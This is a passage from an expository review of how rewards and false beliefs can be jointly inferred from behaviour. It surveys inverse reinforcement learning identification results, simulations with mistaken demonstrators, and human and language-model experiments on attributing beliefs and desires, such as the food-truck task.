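Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, prove that, in one economic model, choices can identify both the utility and a possibly incorrect prior belief. In this model, a person faces several options with uncertain payoffs. She starts with a prior belief about the payoffs and can learn more at a cost, which is λ times the amount of information, measured as in Shannon's information theory. Economists call this *rational inattention*, because she learns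 only as much as is worth the cost. When the payoffs turn out to be v, she chooses option j with probability

P(j | v) = P₀(j) exp( vⱼ / λ ) / Σ P₀(k) exp( vₖ / λ ), summing over options k

This is the softmax rule with an extra weight P₀(j), the average probability, under her prior, that she will choose j. The payoffs determine how her choices respond to what is true, and the prior affects the weights.

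For example, suppose an investment pays either 1 or −1, and doing nothing pays 0. An observer who knows these payoffs sees her invest 87.3% of the time when the payoff is 1 and 48.2% when it is −1. The log odds of investing differ by 2, as do the payoffs, so λ is 1. Dividing out the exponential then gives P₀ = 71.6%. P₀ is the average of 87.3% and 48.2%, weighted by her prior, so she thinks a good payoff has a probability of (71.6 − 48.2) / (87.3 − 48.2), or 60%. If good payoffs actually occur 30% of the time, she is too optimistic. The calculation doesn't use the true frequency, because her choices in each case depend only on her prior, the payoffs and λ.

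Kristensen and Zhu do not assume that the observer knows the payoffs. Instead, they use observed characteristics, such as prices, that shift the payoffs. This requires several restrictions:

- Each payoff is the sum of a part she knows and a part she is uncertain about. Her prior about the uncertain part doesn't depend on the known part or on her cost of information.
- The cost of information has Shannon's form.
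- The observed characteristics vary enough and are independent of anything the observer cannot see.
- She chooses every option with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Identifying the prior also requires that people not differ in ways the observer cannot see. If they do, the observer can still identify how the observed characteristics affect payoffs, but can identify the prior only by assuming that it is close to the true distribution.

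The method works because the decision-maker learns something about the actual payoffs before she chooses. The person who never notices that the roads have swapped learns nothing, so her choices do not respond to the truth. In Kristensen and Zhu's model, someone with a very high cost of information always picks the option that looks best under her prior, which violates the last restriction on the list. The model covers only one-off choices. For sequential choices, Kristensen and Zhu cite a 2021 paper by An and colleagues, whose method recovers preferences and possibly wrong beliefs about transitions but also needs exclusion restrictions.

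### Where the missing information comes from

All these proofs fill in an unknown with information that doesn't come from the behaviour being explained. Richens and Everitt's observer has to know the reward, Lang and colleagues' learner has to know the belief matrix, and Kristensen and Zhu have to specify what people give up to get information. Some of this can be measured, for example by asking people what they expect to happen or by letting them choose between gambles with stated odds. The rest has to be assumed, and behaviour alone may not reveal that an assumption is wrong.

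## Simulations with demonstrators who hold wrong world models

In a simulation, researchers program the demonstrator's reward and false belief themselves, so they can measure exactly how wrong a learner's answer is. Behaviour alone cannot reveal both the reward and the belief, so researchers who try to recover both restrict the possible answers or use outside knowledge.

### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

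Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the joint problem. Their learner sees only trajectories and estimates the reward, the believed dynamics B and the true dynamics T. Each has its own parameters, and the learner looks for the values that make the trajectories most likely, by maximising

Σ [ log π(a | s) + log T(s′ | s, a) ], summing over all observed steps

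The policy π depends on the reward and on B, while the second term depends only on T.

The learner repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that raises this total. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with λ = 1, a small change in a parameter changes log π(a | s) by its effect on Q(s, a) minus its average effect on the Q-values of all the actions in that state. The effect on Q has three parts: the change in the immediate reward, the change in B multiplied by the values of the next states, and the discounted average of the effects one step later. Herman and colleagues prove that this calculation always converges to a single gradient. Different combinations of reward and belief may still fit equally well, because the learner can make an observed action look better either by raising its reward or by changing B so that the action seems to lead to better states.

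They tested the method on a satellite photograph, which they turned into a grid of open ground and forest. A simulated traveller could move in four directions or stay put. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in the forest, so she had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer, more reliable routes. Her reward was a weighted sum of two features, the brightness of the square (which favoured roads) and whether it was the goal.

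Herman and colleagues' method predicted new trips better than a standard learner that first estimated the dynamics by counting transitions. It needed far fewer demonstrations, and it did better when the researchers transferred the learnt reward and dynamics to a second photograph. The improvement came from treating choices as evidence about the dynamics. If a traveller who knows the area keeps walking around a forest, moves in the forest probably fail often, even if nobody has seen her try one.

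This reasoning works only if the traveller is right about the forest. She always was in the experiments, because Herman and colleagues set her believed dynamics, B, equal to the real dynamics, T. If she had been wrong, the learner's estimate of the real dynamics would have included her mistake. Theirs was the first method with separate parameters for false beliefs, but they did not test it on a demonstrator who had any.

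Other restrictions narrowed the possible answers. The reward had only two weights, and the whole map shared nine sets of transition probabilities, with one set for each direction on each type of ground and one for staying put. Each set has five probabilities that must sum to one, so there are 36 free probabilities and 38 unknowns. A policy with five actions supplies four independent numbers per square, so ten squares supply 40. As before, counting shows only that a unique answer is possible. The choice of features also restricts the reward, because one that depends only on brightness and the goal cannot include a preference for walking north.

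### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Two years later, *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) used tasks with known rewards to separate the two unknowns. The learner first estimates a user's believed dynamics, B, from her behavior on these tasks. It then runs ordinary IRL on her behavior in a new task, with B in place of T.

In the first stage, each task i has its own action values Qᵢ, but all tasks share the same B. The learner minimises

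− Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

where

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ B(s′ | s, a) ( rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′) )

The first sum is small when the Q-values predict the user's actions well. The gap δᵢ is zero when those Q-values satisfy the soft Bellman equation under B, and ρ sets the penalty for violating it. The learner does not fit B to the observed transitions, because the user may have expected different outcomes.

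Even with a known reward, one task can leave the beliefs ambiguous. If the user always heads for the same target, her actions are consistent with a belief that every action leads there. Several tasks help because the same B has to explain her actions toward different targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried a second restriction, in which the user is wrong only about which action does what, so the result she expects from pressing "left" must be the real result of one of the available actions.

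The test used a grid of 49 squares, each of which could be the target. The simulated user mixed up what her four buttons did, so she might press "left" expecting to move down. The learner estimated her beliefs better as it saw more tasks, and the estimation was much easier when she made the same mix-up on every square than when the mix-up varied from square to square. The second restriction helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere but had varying effects when it differed between squares.

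In another test, the simulated user steered a point towards a target as if the arrow keys set its speed, when they actually set its acceleration, and so kept overshooting. The learner correctly inferred that the user believed there was no inertia.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether the learnt beliefs improved IRL, using the grid with the uniform mix-up. They trained a policy on each inferred reward and measured how much true reward it collected. Standard IRL, which assumed the user knew what her buttons did, failed to learn the reward. With the learnt beliefs, the same IRL algorithm recovered the reward accurately. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated the reward and the beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that finding the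 right beliefs is then usually too difficult.

The learner in this test could assign rewards only to squares. If it could also have assigned them to buttons, standard IRL could have fitted the confused user's behavior exactly by inferring that she preferred particular buttons. A machine trained on that reward would have repeated her mistakes.

The method also assumes that the user's beliefs are the same in every task and do not improve with practice. That may be true of someone who has used a robot arm for a while and still finds it awkward. It is less plausible for someone who has pressed "left" a thousand times and seen herself move down each time.

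### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known rewards. The learner represented the players' beliefs by drawing 100 random settings of the game's physics, such as engine power and game speed, and estimating how much weight to put on each.

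The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The physics that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real game, with weaker forces and slower motion. To help the players, the learner used this estimate to work out where a player expected the craft to go when she pressed a key. It then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game.

Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, switching halfway through. With help, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. For each new player, the helper used a model trained on earlier participants' unassisted play. A model trained afterwards on that player's own play was the same.

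This is good evidence that the slower physics describes something systematic about how people play, but it may not describe what they believe. A player who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues point out that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler model because the real one is too demanding. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and the study had no condition that slowed the craft without using the estimated beliefs, so the better landings don't show whether players had false beliefs or slow reactions.

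The study did not test reward inference either, since everyone knew the aim was to land between the flags. The evidence that learnt beliefs lead to better inferred rewards comes from the simulated user with the mixed-up buttons.

### A prior on how accurate the demonstrator is

When no tasks with known rewards are available, a learner can assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are probably close to the truth. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this assumption into a prior with an adjustable strength, written here as κ. Their learner chooses the reward and the believed dynamics that maximise the average, over all observed steps, of

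log π(a | s) + κ log B(s′ | s, a)

The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs explain the demonstrator's actions. The second measures how well her supposed beliefs predict what happened. When κ is zero, her beliefs can be anything that helps explain her actions, but when κ is very large, they have to match the observed transitions.

The example of the person at the junction who misjudges the roads shows the effect of κ. Suppose the learner is given that the café is worth 4 to her and that she has no preference between the roads. Its data are a long record in which she turns left 80% of the time, and reaches the café on 50% of her trips by the left road and 90% by the right. The table shows the beliefs that maximise the formula.

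| Strength of the prior, κ | Inferred belief about left road | Inferred belief about right road | Left turns the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 18% |

With a weak prior, the learner correctly infers that she thinks the left road is better by 0.35. It doesn't recover her actual estimates of 0.85 and 0.50, because many pairs have that difference and the prior favors the pair that best matches what happened on her trips. With a strong prior, the learner concludes that she knows the roads, and it can no longer explain why she turns left.

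The strength of the prior, κ, matters in the table because the learner already knows her reward. If the learner can also infer a liking for the left road, every κ above zero gives the same answer, because accurate beliefs and a liking of 2.99 explain her turns perfectly and predict the outcomes as well as possible. The same is true in longer problems if the reward is fully flexible. Only the second term then distinguishes between sets of beliefs, so even the slightest preference for accurate beliefs has the same effect as assuming them.

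Wei and colleagues note that without a restriction of this kind, a learner cannot distinguish between "truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics". They say that their prior reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent".

They illustrate the prior on a grid of 25 squares, where an expert walks from one corner to the opposite one. The learner estimates how strongly the expert wants to reach each square. The estimates sum to 1, so the correct values are 1 for the goal and 0 elsewhere. With κ at 0.001, the goal got only 0.21, and some distant squares got 0.12. With κ at 0.5 and 10, the goal got 0.43 and 0.41, and most of the rest went to neighbouring squares. A learner that estimated the dynamics first and then kept them fixed gave the goal 0.36.

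The learner with the weak prior also inferred that the expert believed she could move diagonally, which the grid does not allow. These moves tended to point towards the goal, so the learner attributed part of the expert's progress to optimistic beliefs about her moves instead of to her rewards.

The expert in this example was competent, so a strong prior happened to be right. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of prior for biased human demonstrators to future work. Their main tests used simulated robots that run, hop or walk. With a strong prior, their two algorithms beat the earlier methods in six of nine settings and came very close to matching them in another two.

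Those scores measure how well the robots move, and the algorithms do well partly because of what they assume about the dynamics where data are missing. A strong prior fixes the believed dynamics in the states the expert visited. Elsewhere, the learner is free to choose them, and its objective favours dynamics under which its own policy performs badly. Training against this pessimistic model makes the policy cautious in unfamiliar situations. This helps train robots, but there's no reason to think the expert shares the pessimism.

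### How far errors in the assumed model spread

Any practical model of a person's beliefs will be slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much error this causes in the inferred reward. They assume that the reward depends on a few unknown parameters, which the data would identify if the learner's model of the demonstrator were correct. This rules out the pairs of rewards that produce identical behaviour, which the worst-case theorems of Skalse and Abate rely on.

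In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can still cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any data set with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model but makes the learner's squared error more than half of the largest possible. They make her much more likely to choose the actions in the data, but only within intervals so narrow that her policy as a whole barely changes. She has this tendency only if her reward has one particular value, so the actions are strong evidence for that value, but a learner that uses the assumed model infers a different one.

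Nobody would expect a real person to behave like this, and their second theorem excludes such cases. It requires the log-probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

(2 / c) × the divergence between the true and assumed policies

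The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The condition can fail even in simple problems, such as Hong and colleagues' grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

For false beliefs about the dynamics, they bound the divergence by 2 |A| |R|max d / (1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and d measures the gap between believed and assumed dynamics, as in Viano and colleagues' bound. In their grid worlds, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the bound is 75,000 × d. Misplacing one percentage point of probability makes d = 0.02 and the bound 1,500, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful, so the case for optimism depends on their experiments.

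In the grid worlds, the demonstrator could walk to a distant goal past squares of lava or stop at a nearer square with a smaller reward. She had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction but believed the chance was lower, so she was too willing to head for the goal. The learner inferred how much she valued the goal, assuming that she knew the risk. The error in its estimate grew with her mistake, without sudden jumps and less than proportionally to the divergence between the policies. The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander when the simulated pilot was wrong about the power of the thrusters, and also when she was still learning to fly.

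For a test on real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players again failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was, using a model of the player. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and mixed in more and more of the human policy. The error in the inferred location fell steadily as the model came closer to how people played.

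This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve models of people, but the test made the learner's task easy in two ways. First, the only unknown was the position of the pad, so the learner could not attribute a crash to a preference for crashing or for a particular thruster. Second, the learner improved its model by mixing in the policy it was trying to explain. Someone who has only the recordings and does not know what the players wanted could not construct that mixture.

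*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which cites the worst case, instead uses supervised learning to infer a reward directly from behaviour, however poor. The learner no longer needs an explicit model of the person's mistakes, but it does need training examples with known rewards.

### Simulated drivers who ignore ice

In the experiments so far, researchers knew about the false belief because they had given it to the demonstrator or could see people crashing. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) examines a case in which the learner's results suggest that something is wrong.

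A simulated driver moves up a grid towards a goal with a reward of 100. Hitting a traffic cone carries a penalty of 10, and hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip. Ice itself carries no reward or penalty, but a car on ice slips to the left or right with probability 0.4 and may hit something.

The driver has limited attention. At the start of each trip, she chooses a set of objects to think about and plans the best route as if the others weren't there. She tends to choose sets that lead to good plans and contain few objects, but she is also biased against noticing ice. When she leaves out an ice patch, she plans with a false model of the world in which that part of the road is safe.

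Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 trajectories from such a driver and gave them to an IRL learner built on the assumption that she knew about the ice. To simplify the task, they supplied the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. The learner could explain her driving over ice by adding a bonus for any ice patch and another for patches between cones. It could also adjust her discount factor and two kinds of randomness in her choices.

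No combination reproduced the simulated driver's behaviour. She used two ice patches about equally often, while the best-fitting IRL policy used the first and mostly avoided the second. That policy was also much more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A model that allowed for her inattention fitted better, as expected, because it had the same form as the program that generated the data.

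The belief-error term suggests why the bonuses were not enough. To make a well-informed driver behave like one who ignores the ice, the learner must pay her for the danger that the real driver doesn't see, and this danger depends on what is next to the ice. Suppose there are cones on both sides of one patch. A slip costs 10, so the unseen danger is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If another patch has a parked car on one side and clear road on the other, half of the slips end in a crash, which costs 100 and also forfeits the goal. The unseen danger is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 200 = 40. A single bonus cannot be both 4 and 40. A bonus of 4 leaves the second patch too dangerous, and a bonus of 40 makes the first one absurdly attractive. (These figures ignore discounting and the costs of ordinary moves, and the layout is invented.)

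### When a poor fit is a warning

A poor fit shows that at least one of the learner's assumptions is false. Here, the learner assumed that the driver knew about the ice, that she cared about ice only in two simple ways, and that her choices otherwise had a certain kind of noise. If the restrictions on the reward are well founded, the assumption that she knew about the ice is the most likely to be false.

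A fully flexible reward would remove the warning. If the learner could set a separate bonus for every action in every square, it could assign a bonus of 4 to one patch and 40 to the other. Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that some reward of this kind matches the driver's choices in every square arbitrarily closely. The resulting policy would visit each patch as often as she does. The learner would then infer that she likes driving on ice and likes it more next to parked cars.

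Her inattention could still show in the order of her choices. She decides at the start of a trip what to ignore, so her choice at the first patch can help predict her choice at the second, even when she approaches the second from the same square. A soft-optimal policy cannot reproduce this link because its action probabilities depend only on the current square. To detect the link, the learner would have to compare whole trips instead of counting the actions taken in each square.

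Noise parameters can also hide the misfit. The learner in this experiment made up for part of it by treating the driver as erratic. Someone who looked only at the estimated bonuses might conclude that she likes ice a little and drives carelessly. A better check is to fit a policy by imitation, without any reward, and compare its predictions with the learner's on trips not used to fit either one. If imitation does clearly better, the behaviour has a regular pattern that the learner's rewards cannot explain.

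The strength of the warning depends on which rewards the learner rules out. At the junction, a learner whose reward can depend only on the café gets no warning, because a wish to avoid the café fits the demonstrator's choices perfectly. If the learner also rules out a dislike of the café, its best fit gives the café no value and predicts a left turn 50% of the time. A record of 24 left turns in 30 trips is about 320 times as likely from someone who turns left 80% of the time as from someone who does so half the time, so the poor fit would soon be detectable. It would not show whether the demonstrator misjudged the roads or liked the left one.

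### What learners can recover about attention and beliefs

After showing that rewards alone could not explain the driver's behavior, Banerjee and colleagues tried to measure her biases directly. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice ice, cones and parked cars, and observed each on 125 trips. The learner was given the rewards, and it estimated the biases about ice and cones well but those about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver biased against noticing parked cars usually attends to them. Because the bias rarely affects what she does, the most dangerous blind spots can be hard to detect from ordinary driving.

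The method also worked in scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. A simulated driver replaced one car while the others followed their recorded paths, and about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate the biases. The experiment did not measure any human driver's attention, and the rewards were again known. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating rewards and biases together to future work.

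In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer both preferences and beliefs. They simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five of the places are closed. During training, the network received the true preferences and beliefs behind 2,040 trips. It then had to infer them for other trips from the pedestrian's earlier and recent movements.

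The network learnt preferences much better than beliefs. It correctly labelled 76% of places as believed open or believed closed, but this figure makes it look better than it was because most places were believed open. For the places that pedestrians believed closed, its F1 score was 33% out of 100%. (F1 combines the share of these places that the network found with the share of its "closed" labels that were right.) Someone who never goes to a place may think it is closed or may not want to go, and a short record of trips often fits both explanations.

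Doering and colleagues also tested the network with parts removed. Removing the part for preferences made its predictions of destinations much less accurate, while removing the part for beliefs changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. During training, the F1 score for false beliefs fell from a peak of 40% as the network specialized in predicting destinations. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model correctly infers what people believe.

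The beliefs did affect the network's predictions when Doering and colleagues changed them. If the input specified that a pedestrian thought a place was closed, the network usually predicted a lower probability that she would go there. Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone identifies beliefs. They could train and check the network only because the simulation supplied the true beliefs, which records of real people's movements do not include.

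## Experiments on how people judge others' beliefs and wants

People face the same ambiguity as an inverse reinforcement learner whenever they watch one another act. Psychologists study how people resolve it by showing volunteers short journeys and asking what the traveller wanted and believed.

### The food-truck task

Several later studies build on the food-truck task in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). A student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, which sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean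 one.

People who watched this judged that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. They attributed to him a false belief and a desire for something that isn't in the scene.

They could do this because they knew what he could see at each step. Once he has rounded the building, he knows which truck is there, so choosing Korean over Lebanese food shows that he prefers Korean. He therefore did not make the detour for Lebanese food, which leaves Mexican food as the reason. This inference assumes he cares only about food and the effort of walking. If he might also enjoy a stroll around the building, the same path would fit accurate beliefs and no interest in Mexican food.

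Even then, an observer cannot tell from the path how strong his belief and his desire are. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that checking the far spot takes 1 unit of effort whatever he finds. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the Mexican truck is there and values it 4 units more than the Korean one, he expects the detour to gain him 2 units, minus the effort. He expects the same gain if he thinks the chance is 10% and values the Mexican truck 20 units more. The observer needs a prior to choose between these explanations.

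Baker and colleagues modelled the observer with Bayes' rule. Their model starts with roughly equal probabilities for a range of beliefs and desires, then works out which combinations best explain the student's path. It assumes that he learns from what he sees and takes efficient routes, with some softmax noise. The researchers fitted the amount of noise to the volunteers' answers.

Sixteen volunteers from a university subject pool rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings in 73 scenarios with their full model and with three simpler ones. One made the accurate-belief assumption, so the student always knew where the trucks were. Another assumed he didn't mind how far he walked. The third ignored his beliefs and wants and predicted the ratings from movement, such as whether he walked towards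 a truck.

In a second experiment, 176 people knew what the student wanted but could not see the food carts. He preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and the Afghan and Burmese carts might each be closed. In one scenario he could see the cart in the north, went to look in the west, and then came back to eat in the north. People inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghan cart was in the west but closed.

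The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, on scenarios that the researchers did not use to fit it.

| Model of the observer | What the student wants | What he believes | Where the carts are (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always has accurate beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

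The model that assumes the student's beliefs are accurate could not predict the belief ratings at all, because it cannot represent a student who is wrong. It also predicted the desire ratings less well, because it cannot attribute a detour to the student's hope of finding a truck that isn't there.

The full model predicted belief ratings less well than desire ratings. The desire ratings hardly changed between scenarios of the same general type, but the belief ratings shifted with small changes in the layout, and the model captured only part of those shifts. The movement cues, with separately fitted weights for beliefs and desires, predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model, so the belief ratings alone don't show that people reason about minds. The success of a single model in predicting both kinds of rating, and the much worse performance of movement cues in the second experiment,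 are better evidence for joint inference.

### Shortcuts that only some people notice

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave IRL learners and people the same test. In their motivating example, Alice wants a coffee and strongly prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard with buildings on every side. Alice doesn't know that some of the buildings are unlocked and that she could walk through them, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she does know concludes that she prefers fast food.

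Rane and colleagues turned this example into mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blocks of three by three blue squares stand in the way. The dark blue squares are solid, but anyone can walk through the light blue ones. The researchers simulated four demonstrators, who either knew they could walk through the light squares or treated every block as solid, and who preferred either pink or yellow. Each walked through three mazes. In two of them, the only way to reach the pink goal was through the light squares. The demonstrator who preferred pink but treated every block as solid therefore went to pink once and to yellow twice.

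One learner inferred only the reward and assumed that every demonstrator planned with the true dynamics. The other inferred the reward R and the believed dynamics B together:

P(R, B | path) ∝ P(path | R, B) × P(R, B)

A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows why the learners disagree about this demonstrator. Suppose someone who thinks she can reach both goals goes to the one she likes less 10% of the time. The reward-only learner assumes she could always reach both. The probability of one trip to pink and two to yellow is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers pink, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers yellow. Starting from even odds, this learner assigns a 90% probability to her preferring yellow.

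The joint learner also considers that she may not know about the light squares. In that case yellow was her only option in two mazes, so those trips are not evidence of what she wants. The remaining trip, to pink, has a probability of 0.9 if she prefers pink and 0.1 if she prefers yellow. If the learner starts with equal probabilities for all four kinds of demonstrator, it ends with an 83% probability that she prefers pink.

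Rane and colleagues then showed 100 people replays of the same paths. Participants answered two true-or-false questions about each demonstrator: whether she realised she could walk through the light squares, and whether she preferred the pink goal to the yellow one. The table shows how many participants got the preference right and how the learners performed.

| Demonstrator | People who were right about the preference | Reward-only learner | Joint learner |
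|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the light squares, prefers pink | 99% | Right | Right |
| Knows about the light squares, prefers yellow | 98% | Right | Right |
| Doesn't know, prefers pink | 70% | Confidently wrong | Right |
| Doesn't know, prefers yellow | 98% | Right | Right |

People's answers about preferences had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint learner's and 0.757 with the reward-only learner's. The comparison covers only four demonstrators, and the whole gap comes from the one in the third row. Two learners that answered with complete certainty every time would get exactly these correlations. The joint learner's answers therefore matched the majority's but did not reflect people's uncertainty. Thirty of the 100 participants gave the same wrong answer as the reward-only learner.

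The instructions also made the task easier. They told participants that the light squares can be hard to see, that people always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that the pink goal may seem out of reach to someone not paying attention to those squares. The experiment shows that most people can use this explanation once they have heard it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

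The joint learner had similar help, because the researchers specified which feature of the maze a demonstrator might misunderstand and gave it only a few possible rewards and beliefs. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple model would not be enough outside the laboratory, where people can misunderstand countless features.

### Which beliefs people mention, and what context adds

People also have to decide which of someone's many beliefs to mention. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025), 41 participants watched a player search boxes for the keys to a treasure chest. The player often had false beliefs about what was in the boxes. In each of 18 scenarios, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how natural it felt to say them.

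The probability that a statement was true correlated only weakly with the rankings (0.36), though the researchers had deliberately chosen plausible statements, which left less for this measure to explain. A measure of whether the belief caused the player's actions correlated much more strongly (0.81). It combined the chance that the player would have acted differently without the belief with the chance that she would have acted as she did with it. For example, if a player walks to box 1, people prefer to say that she thinks the key is in box 1, even though she almost certainly also believes that the box she just emptied is empty.

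When people describe one another, they favour beliefs that make sense of the behaviour, so a learner's training data drawn from these descriptions will leave out beliefs that had no effect on it. In this study everyone knew that the player wanted the chest, so participants never had to decide whether a false belief or an unusual want explained the player's behaviour.

Observers also use what they know about the social setting. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) asked 481 people how much two others liked the food they were eating together, and another 237 to judge both their liking and the effort their options involved. The answers depended on the relationship between the two. For example, when two people in a formal relationship bit into the same burrito, observers were more likely to infer that sharing it less intimately would have been a lot of trouble, perhaps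 because the cutlery was far away. The observers assumed that something else had outweighed the awkwardness. To infer this, they needed to know how awkward sharing a burrito would be for those two people, which they could not learn from the action alone.

### Language models on similar tasks

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tests language models on a version of the food-truck task that uses restaurants. Someone passes an open Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and returns to eat Chinese food. When asked to weigh 20 hypotheses about this person's tastes, GPT-4o gave a probability of only 1.2% to the best explanation, that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. Two other, more elaborate prompting methods made the model more confident that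 the person preferred Chinese food, which is the mistake a reward-only learner makes.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o how likely each move would be under each hypothesis and combined its answers using Bayes' rule, which raised the probability of the best explanation to 48.4%. The model could therefore predict behaviour from a given set of wants reasonably well, but had difficulty inferring wants from behaviour.

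*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Baker and colleagues' original scenarios. The table shows each model's correlation with people's average ratings.

| System | What the student believes | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given a formal description of the scene | 0.03 | 0.19 |
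| Gemini 2.0 Flash for the description, Bayesian program for the inference | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The last two rows use the same kind of formal description, so trouble reading the pictures cannot be the only reason Gemini did badly by itself.

A model could also do well on one task without a general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka et al., 2026) tests this with two stories that have the same logical structure. In one, a character chooses between fruit in a nearby box and fruit in a basket across the room. In the other, a character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. An observer with a general understanding should draw matching conclusions from matching choices. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78 between the two stories, but its inferences about desires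 correlated at only 0.18, and its joint inferences about both at 0.39.

GPT-4o and o3 are old models, so these results do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do on the food-truck task. More recently, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine frontier models on a related task, the Director Task, in which someone asks for an object but cannot see everything the listener can see. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models ignored the difference in viewpoint on 78% of trials. This error is close to the accurate-belief assumption, since it treats the other person as knowing whatever the observer knows. Step-by-step reasoning corrected it in several models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, finds that language models match people on static tests, but the connection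 between the beliefs they represent and the actions they plan is still brittle.

### Whether observers' shared assumptions are right

Most of these studies score a system by how closely it matches people's judgements because, as Ying, Truong and colleagues point out, there is no ground truth to compare it with. People tend to agree with each other. In a set of maze tasks in the same paper, the judgements of one half of the participants correlated with those of the other half at 0.73 to 0.80. But people who start from the same assumptions will agree even if those assumptions are wrong.

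The mazes with the light squares do have right answers, because the researchers programmed the demonstrators. They also chose to make half of the demonstrators unaware of the light squares. If only 1% of people missed the squares, then in the simplified calculation above, 82% of those who went once to pink and twice to yellow would prefer yellow, and the majority's answer would usually be wrong. Pink is the better guess only if more than about 8% of people miss the squares, and an observer cannot learn that percentage from the paths of people who walk this way.

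On questions with right answers, people do worse when the person they are judging has false beliefs. Gelpí and colleagues report human scores on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about someone looking for things in an apartment. People identified the person's goal 86% of the time when that person's beliefs were true and 77% of the time when they were false. The accuracy of Gelpí and colleagues' method, used with GPT-4, fell from 78% to 47%.

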